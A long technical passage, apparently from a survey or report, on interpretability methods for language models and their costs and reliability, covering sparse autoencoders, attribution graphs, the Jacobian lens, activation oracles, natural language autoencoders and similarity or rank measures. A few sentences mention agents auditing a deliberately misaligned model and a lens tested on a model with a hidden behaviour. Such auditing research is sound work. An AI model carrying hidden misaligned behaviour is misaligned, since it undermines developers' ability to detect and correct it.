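Saturation shows how many directions a layer uses, but not what they represent. To learn what they represent in a large language model, researchers have to split its activations into readable parts and interpret each one. Splitting the activations takes mostly computing time, while interpreting the parts takes mostly labour, which is the bigger problem for a company that trains its own models.

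### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

The obvious parts to read are neurons, the individual numbers inside each layer's feed-forward part. A researcher can collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common, but often the texts seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

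The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so measuring one concept picks up little of another. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once.

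*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the two terms in its title are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity when a neuron responds to several things, while superposition is a hypothesis about how the network packs its concepts. A neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the readable parts are the hidden directions, and a sparse autoencoder is a way of finding them. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

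$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one dictionary entry, and each column of $W_d$ is that entry's direction. The output $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

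The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation. The second penalises using many entries, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries but a worse copy. The columns of $W_d$ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging the columns. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used a variant in which each entry has its own threshold and the penalty depends on the number of active entries instead of their total strength.

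The loss does not require an entry to mean anything to a person. Researchers hope that a short list of active entries will be readable because the network's own concepts are sparse. Someone still has to look at the texts that activate an entry and name it.

### What the computing costs

Take the example model with 32 layers of width 4,096, and give each layer a dictionary of 65,536 entries, 16 times its width. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of entry and dimension, so one layer's dictionary has

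$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \approx 537 \text{ million weights}$$

All 32 have about 17 billion, more than twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model they are supposed to explain.

They are still quick to train, because they need few tokens. At 6 operations per weight per token, training them on 4 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times 17.2 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

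Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, and training the dictionaries adds less than 0.1% to that. Running the model to produce the activations increases the dictionaries' compute by about an eighth. Together, producing the activations and training the dictionaries take roughly 325 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of peak speed, slightly more than one of Hugging Face's main ablations.

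This estimate assumes one dictionary per layer and the right settings on the first try. Published projects have been much bigger. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma Scope, including over 400 in the main release, because they covered three places per layer, several dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity. They used at least $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 14% of the computation used to pretrain the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, which Gemma Scope covers most fully. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times the combined size of the five Gemma 3 models it covers.

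| Job | Operations | Compared with pretraining the example model |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary for one layer | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.002% |
| Dictionaries for all 32 layers | $4.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.06% |
| Gemma Scope | at least $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 9% |
| All 32 layers at 267 checkpoints | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 15% |

For a company that has just pretrained a model, training a basic set of dictionaries requires a negligible amount of additional compute. An outside group with one eight-GPU machine could train the same set in under two days, but a project the size of Gemma Scope would take that machine more than seven months.

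Analysing a model repeatedly during training also takes a lot of compute, because a dictionary describes only one set of weights and each checkpoint needs its own. The last row of the table uses the number of checkpoints that Ai2 published for OLMo 2 1B. Analysing small experiments this way also takes substantial compute. For a model shaped like OLMo 2 1B, training dictionaries 16 times as wide as each layer would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would increase the compute for a Hugging Face ablation by about a fifth.

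Reusing an old dictionary on a new checkpoint avoids most of this. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the pretrained 9-billion-parameter model also reconstructed the activations of its instruction-tuned version well. A developer can check this in minutes by measuring the reconstruction error on a few thousand tokens, and retrain only if it has risen. But this check can miss a concept the model has just learned, because the concept may account for too little variance to change the error much. The developer would then keep a dictionary with no entry for the concept they wanted to see. Retraining from scratch can produce a different dictionary even if the model has not changed, since Barez and colleagues list instability between random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

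### Too many features to read

The example dictionaries have 2.1 million entries in total, far too many for people to label, so researchers have used language models instead. In the original form of this automated interpretability, a model reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it.

Even when features are labelled, there can be too many to read. A sparse autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of active features, many of them for syntax or particular words. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. If 50 features are active for each token, a 500-token answer normally gives 25,000 feature activations per layer, whereas the averaged version gives 50.

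The idea was tested on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one conversation, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words and phrases. Averaged features would therefore probably suit a developer looking for broad habits better than one looking for a single bad token.

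### Attribution graphs

A dictionary shows which features were active, but not how one led to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace these connections. A researcher might use one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin".

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, called a cross-layer transcoder. It uses a sparse dictionary, but predicts what the feed-forward parts will output instead of copying what goes in. One entry can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones.
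2. Run the prompt through the original model and hold its attention pattern fixed. Add an error term wherever the substitute gets the output wrong, so that the total matches the original.
3. Compute how much each active feature influenced each later one. With attention fixed, the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is just $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the weights along every path between them.
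4. Delete the features and connections that contributed little to the answer.
5. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature, and group features with similar meanings. In this case the groups stood for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin".
6. Change a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the Texas features with California ones in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model answered "Sacramento".

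Step 6 matters because the graph describes the substitute model rather than the original. When the transcoder fully replaced the feed-forward parts, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. The method also does not explain why the model attended where it did, since step 2 takes the attention pattern as given.

Most of the labour is in step 5. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per graph, that is about 12 hours of expert work for each prompt explained, although people presumably abandon some hopeless cases early. Each result covers one prompt, but a developer choosing between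 two data mixtures needs to know how the model behaves on thousands.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, showed in November 2025 that circuits built from a model's own neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. A developer could therefore trace influences without training a transcoder, but would still have to interpret the resulting circuits.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives up much of a dictionary's detail in exchange for a very low price. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, it uses one matrix:

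$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ would change the final layer at the same token or any later token $t'$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to output from its effect in one particular text. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's last step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

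Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens's top word in the middle layers is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

For *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, the reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments. They found the lens quick to build because ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens for their main model. With 25 such prompts, the example model would need about 102,000 backward passes, or $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the computation needed to train its dictionaries. Refitting the lens at all 267 checkpoints would still take less computation than training one set of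 dictionaries. The team also fitted a lens to a model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, in about an hour on eight GPUs.

The lens requires few resources, but it can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones also make no sense. The reviewer expected false positives and recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses, not for confirming them. One reader then tested it on a model with a known hidden behaviour. The lens gave no false signal on the controls, but it didn't beat a simple word-counting method by the margin the reader had set in advance.

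Ayonrinde and Lindsey traced part of the noise to a minority of token positions that distort the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each and learns a weight for each matrix. The weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so existing code can use it unchanged. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses of the original kind for 36 open models.

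### Models that describe activations in words

Ideally, a developer could read a sentence about an activation instead of a list of features or words. One approach, described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025), is to train a language model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In an informal test, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model write about the film *Her*, and its answer contained three factual errors. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were errors. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well, so the researchers did not pursue this use.

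Oracles also invent answers and give vague ones. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this with better training data, activations from more layers and a different way of feeding them in. The oracles became more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. An oracle's answer also doesn't show how far to trust it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on a task where the oracle had to recover a secret word. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. This works only if the developer already knows the possible answers, and then a probe may be enough.

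Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

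This takes more compute than the other readable methods. Each pair handles one layer, and every description requires generating text. At 200 tokens per description, describing every token of a 1,000-token document means generating 200,000 tokens. Neuronpedia hosts a smaller version for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which works for simple concepts but not for complicated ones such as planning a rhyme.

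The descriptions contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) split descriptions from four autoencoders released by Anthropic into individual claims and compared them with the text the model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. For a passage about a performer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

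The same descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, another language model could answer questions about the passage's topic, sentiment or grammar with 79–86% accuracy, and could pick the true continuation from ten options more than 96% of the time. The invented surnames, for example, were wrong but gave partial information about the right one.

Lek and colleagues' standard is also strict in that a correct statement about what the model was going to write next would count as unsupported if the passage did not imply it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reported the problem themselves, found that descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

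When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the text, so a false phrase that points to the right activation gets the same reward as a true one. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder that started from deliberately implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, while 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

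As a remedy, Lek and colleagues reward descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, instead of just their average. This slowed the growth of invented claims and kept most of the gains in usefulness. It doesn't reward truth directly, so a developer still has to confirm any claim by another method before acting on it.

### Letting agents do the labour

AI agents could do much of the reading, and already do some of it. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the cause more often when they had a natural language autoencoder. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens found that a coding agent could build a fairly good one from the paper, but recommended checking the result against known examples.

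Agents can also test their own explanations more thoroughly than earlier labelling systems did. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on neurons and describe each one. Another model then used only the description to predict where the neuron would be active. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test.

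A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its activations with ones guessed from the description. The replacement repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tests like these matter because nobody will read most of the descriptions. The example model has about 459,000 neurons, so an agent that spent 20,000 tokens on each would use about 9 billion tokens. A company could pay for that once, but probably not for every experiment. Agents also make ordinary ablations easier to run, so they make interpretability more competitive only if they save more labour on it than on ablations.

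### Are neurons readable after all?

All the work on dictionaries is based on the belief that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this belief was largely mistaken. If he is right, developers can read the neurons directly and don't need a dictionary.

In the SwiGLU layers of modern language models, neuron $i$ computes

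$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

and adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream. The vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are fixed weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because $a_i$ can be positive or negative, one neuron can push in two opposite directions, which Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls its poles and examines separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

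Older studies gave much lower figures. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions grew out of one another. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

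Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition in 2019. He now says they misread it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were readable, but 99–100% were after he retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, using the same training data and no extra neurons. This suggests that the architecture made the neurons unreadable, at least in that network. The evidence for language models is weaker, and Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job for a neuron.

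Tigges and colleagues reported in November that the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, rose by only 2.9% when they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters much more than the rest.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the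 sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

Within weeks, the pseudonymous sceptic inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, and repeated the test on 23. To stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left out one part of the model it tested, the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%.

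These results show that there is a lot to read, but each neuron could still have one clear function even if 286,000 of them are needed at once. inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90% claim. The amount still matters to a developer. Dictionaries with 100 active entries per layer would give about 6,200 readings per token in the 62-layer Gemma 3 model, though probably with a different loss in accuracy. Reading neurons directly avoids training a dictionary but may leave far more for an agent to sift through.

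testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry. An explanation is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so it matters which texts Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. This is a request for evidence and not a counterexample, but it applies directly to debugging, since developers mostly investigate inputs on which a model has failed.

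Neurons also have an advantage when a model keeps changing, because the same neurons exist at every checkpoint, whereas a retrained dictionary may have different entries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions and found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. A developer could therefore describe the neurons once, after pretraining, and then look only for those that fine-tuning has changed. Early in pretraining, when neurons' functions are still forming, descriptions would probably go out of date much faster.

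## Whether internal measurements are reliable and predict performance

A developer with the resources to make an internal measurement still needs to know whether it reflects something real about the network and whether it helps predict which design will perform better. Researchers have tested this most carefully on simple numbers, such as similarity scores and counts of the dimensions a representation uses. Some of these numbers don't reflect large changes in what a network can do. Others correlate with performance mainly because both depend on something else, such as model size.

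### Centred kernel alignment

Developers can compare two representations to find out whether a new training recipe changed what a layer encodes, or whether neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing. They can't compare the activations number by number, because two networks trained from different random starts may encode the same information in different dimensions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), instead compares how each layer arranges the inputs relative to one another. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used similarity scores.

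Let $X$ hold one layer's activations, with a row for each input, and let $Y$ hold the other layer's activations for the same inputs. After subtracting the mean from every column,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{T}Y\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same score comes from making a table of dot products between every pair of inputs for each layer, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

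Suppose layer A outputs two numbers for each of four photographs. The first is 3 for a lion and −3 for a car, and the second is 1 if the photograph was taken by day and −1 if it was taken at night. Layer B keeps only the first number.

| Photograph | Layer A | Layer B | Dot product with "lion by day" in A | The same in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion by day | (3, 1) | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Lion at night | (3, −1) | 3 | 8 | 9 |
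| Car by day | (−3, 1) | −3 | −8 | −9 |
| Car at night | (−3, −1) | −3 | −10 | −9 |

The diagonal of $X^TX$ is 36 and 4, and $Y^TY$ is 36, so

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{36^2}{\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\times 36}\approx 0.994$$

The score is nearly perfect, although layer B has lost all information about day and night. A layer that kept only the second number would score 0.11. CKA uses squared variances, so a direction with a few times more spread than the others dominates the score.

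*POUR* (2025) proves that multiplying all the activations by the same number or rotating them leaves the CKA score unchanged. This is useful because neither change affects the information available to a later layer. Computing the score takes only modest memory and data. The simplest calculation keeps every activation in memory, but *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that averages over small batches. In tests on ImageNet photographs, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that ordinary CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a variant that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

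### Whether similarity scores track what a network does

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good similarity score should respond to changes that affect a network's function but not to changes that don't. They deleted directions from the last-layer representation of BERT, an early language model from Google, starting with those that had the least variance. They also trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their threshold for a noticeable change was the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

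CKA crossed this threshold only after 97% of the directions were removed, when probe accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Another score, PWCCA, crossed it after about 55% of the directions were removed, with accuracy still at 75%, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated layer 7 of two BERT models trained from different seeds as less similar than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method that rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, fell between the two.

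Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger differences in score went with larger differences in behaviour. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What varied between the BERT models | Behaviour compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
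| Seed and number of directions deleted | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All three scores did well when the representations came from different depths, but badly when whole models differed only in their random seeds. Developers usually compare models that are alike in most respects, so the poor results are probably more relevant to them.

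*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and much broader benchmark, ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two tests compared similarity scores with differences in accuracy and in individual outputs. The other four checked whether a measure could distinguish models trained on true or random labels, models that relied on a planted shortcut, models trained with different amounts of image or text alteration, and layers at different distances from one another.

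No measure performed best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even among language models, its results were mixed. For BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, though its correlation with differences in the models' outputs was 0.48. On the shortcut test, which resembles a fault that developers would like to find, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier and 0.38 for BERT, where 1 means perfect separation. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure for the task at hand, but a developer would first need to know which of the six tests resembles that task.

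Researchers can also change the CKA score without changing the network's behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments, apparently those of Davari and colleagues (2022), that adjusted several layers until their CKA scores reached values chosen in advance, while the network's function stayed almost the same. In the example of the four photographs, layer A could produce a third number, 6 for upright photographs and −6 for wide ones, with the lion by day and the car at night being upright. If the next layer multiplies this number by zero, the network's output does not change, but CKA between the old and new versions of layer A is only 0.24.

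*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found the reverse in a network that labels the parts of an image. It used both CKA and model stitching to compare the network before and after training on new classes. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection and measures how well the combination works. CKA showed only minor changes in the later layers, but stitching showed that these changes severely affected the network's function. Stitching takes more work than CKA, but its result is a loss of accuracy, which a developer can understand. CKA's values "do not carry any intuitive meaning", according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025).

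CKA is still a reasonable way to find places to investigate. For example, if several late layers have very similar representations, the network may be deeper than it needs to be. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) treats such similarity as evidence that the layers refine the features little, but not as evidence that each layer copies its input. As with a saturation tail, a developer would have to train a shorter network to check whether the extra depth is needed.

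### What a probe's accuracy shows

Probes have a similar problem. A probe on the enlarged layer A would identify upright photographs perfectly, but the network does not use that information. Real networks can carry unused information too, because training creates no pressure to remove it unless it raises the loss.

A sufficiently flexible probe can also learn a task itself, from activations that contain little more than the identity of each word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For example, "river" might always belong to category 3. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

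A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a flexible probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The flexible probe is more accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's 25-point gap is much better evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. Control tasks work well for words because the same words recur in the test data. For photographs that each appear only once, it is more informative to compare the probe's result with that of a probe on an untrained network.

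Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information, so a developer also needs a causal intervention, such as removing the direction that the probe relies on. Removing a random direction with similar variance serves as a control, because any damage to the activations may hurt performance. If removing the probe's direction has no effect, the network may not use the information, or may store another copy elsewhere.

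### Effective rank and RankMe

Even a measurement that accurately describes a representation may be useless for predicting performance. Effective rank is one of the best-studied candidates. Like layer saturation, it estimates how many dimensions a representation uses, but it needs no threshold such as 99%. For a matrix of activations with singular values $\sigma_k$ (which measure how far the activations extend in each direction),

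$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The result is $d$ if all $d$ singular values are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. For centred activations, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the eight-dimensional layer from the earlier saturation example has an effective rank of about 5.3.

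In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used effective rank to tune image networks that learn without labels. These networks typically learn to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Their training loss is a poor guide to their quality, so developers normally choose settings by training probes on labelled photographs, which they may not have.

The team trained 110 networks with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. They computed each network's rank from 25,600 images, using the output of a few extra layers that such networks have only during training. Within each method, networks with higher rank were generally more accurate. To choose a setting such as the learning rate, they trained a network for each value and picked the value whose network had the highest rank.

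Across nine such choices, the networks chosen without labels averaged about 0.3 percentage points lower ImageNet accuracy than those chosen with labels, and were at most 1.3 points lower. An earlier label-free measure, α-ReQ, was less reliable, and once selected a learning rate that gave 36.2% accuracy when another gave 59.7%.

This success is real but narrow. Garrido and colleagues warn against comparing ranks across training methods, and describe high rank as necessary for good performance but not sufficient. A very low rank limits what a linear probe can separate, because the probe can't use dimensions that the representation lacks, but random noise also has high rank. When the team trained on photographs of 8,142 species, they had to set an upper limit on the rank to avoid picking a bad network, and for one of two settings the choice still lowered performance by 1.5 points.

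The correlation of over 0.99 is between a network's rank on one dataset and its rank on another, not between rank and accuracy. The method reduces the need for labels but not the amount of training, because every candidate has to finish its run before the developer can compare them.

### Effective rank and language models

Developers can already judge a language model's quality from its validation loss, which takes little compute to measure, so an internal measurement needs to add information beyond that. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 108 small models of 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The models differed in size, amount of training data, batch size, learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). The paper measured the effective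 rank of each model's unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token.

Models with higher rank tended to have lower loss, with a Spearman correlation of −0.70. Controlling for the training settings weakened the correlation to −0.13, although it is −0.26 in another of the study's tables. Adding rank to a prediction based on model size, computation and number of tokens did not improve the prediction.

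Batch size explains much of the discrepancy. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, but the loss improved only up to a point, then got worse. Models trained on little data with very large batches therefore had high rank and poor loss. Some of the best small models, trained with little weight decay, had very low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues advise against using a falling rank as a reason to stop a run.

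They also re-examined a case where low rank had seemed harmful. Pythia-14M, a small open model, gets worse near the end of its training just as its rank drops sharply. The team trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither problem appeared. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, had a much lower rank but didn't get worse. Earlier researchers had studied Pythia models almost exclusively, so they couldn't have seen that the two problems can occur separately.

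There are two partial exceptions. Among the 18 models with 75 million parameters, the correlation after controls was still −0.48, so the relationship might be stronger in large models, though 18 is a small sample. Rank also gave some information about how well a model could be compressed. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had low rank and a good loss but deteriorated badly when the team stored their weights with fewer bits, a weakness that the loss alone would not have revealed.

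Li, Li and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They measured dispersion, the average cosine distance between final-layer activations for different texts, and found that it was higher when perplexity was lower. But most of this evidence compares texts within one model. They sorted 100,000 passages by how well a model predicted them, and found that activations were more spread out for the easier passages. This could help a developer find difficult data, but it doesn't show which of two models is better.

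Kulkarni and colleagues' study includes almost the same measurement, the average cosine similarity of final-layer activations. Across their models, its correlation with loss was 0.39, in the same direction as Li and colleagues' result. When training settings were controlled for, the correlation was −0.03.

To compare models, Li and colleagues used a related score computed from the output weights for a few relevant tokens, such as digits for mathematics. The score takes no GPU time to compute, and it correctly ranked nine Qwen models by their performance on a mathematics benchmark. But the models ranged from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and some had special training in mathematics, so a developer could have guessed much of the order from their names. Dispersion also tracked performance across 30 checkpoints of one Olmo model, with correlations above 0.90, but the number of training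 steps probably would have too. Li and colleagues recommend the score only as a coarse filter before a full evaluation.

### Correlation, ranking and cause

Researchers often use results like these to argue that a measurement correlates with performance across existing models, that it ranks candidate designs better than a short training run would, or that changing the measured quantity makes a model better. The correlation is by far the easiest to demonstrate, but developers can do little with it alone.

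A strong correlation can be useless for choosing between similar designs. Suppose a developer has measured four old networks and four new candidates:

| Network | Accuracy | Internal measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 50.0% | 0.20 |
| Old 2 | 60.0% | 0.31 |
| Old 3 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Old 4 | 80.0% | 0.51 |
| Candidate 1 | 90.0% | 0.60 |
| Candidate 2 | 90.4% | 0.62 |
| Candidate 3 | 90.8% | 0.59 |
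| Candidate 4 | 91.2% | 0.61 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.998 across all eight networks but exactly zero among the four candidates. A developer who trusted the measurement would choose candidate 2, which is worse than two of the other three.

More generally, if the accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the measurement estimates accuracy with a random error of $\epsilon$, the correlation is

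$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon^{2}}}$$

With an error of 2 percentage points, the correlation $r$ is 0.99 for networks whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.24 when the standard deviation is half a point. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measurement would identify the better of two networks half a point apart only 57% of the time.

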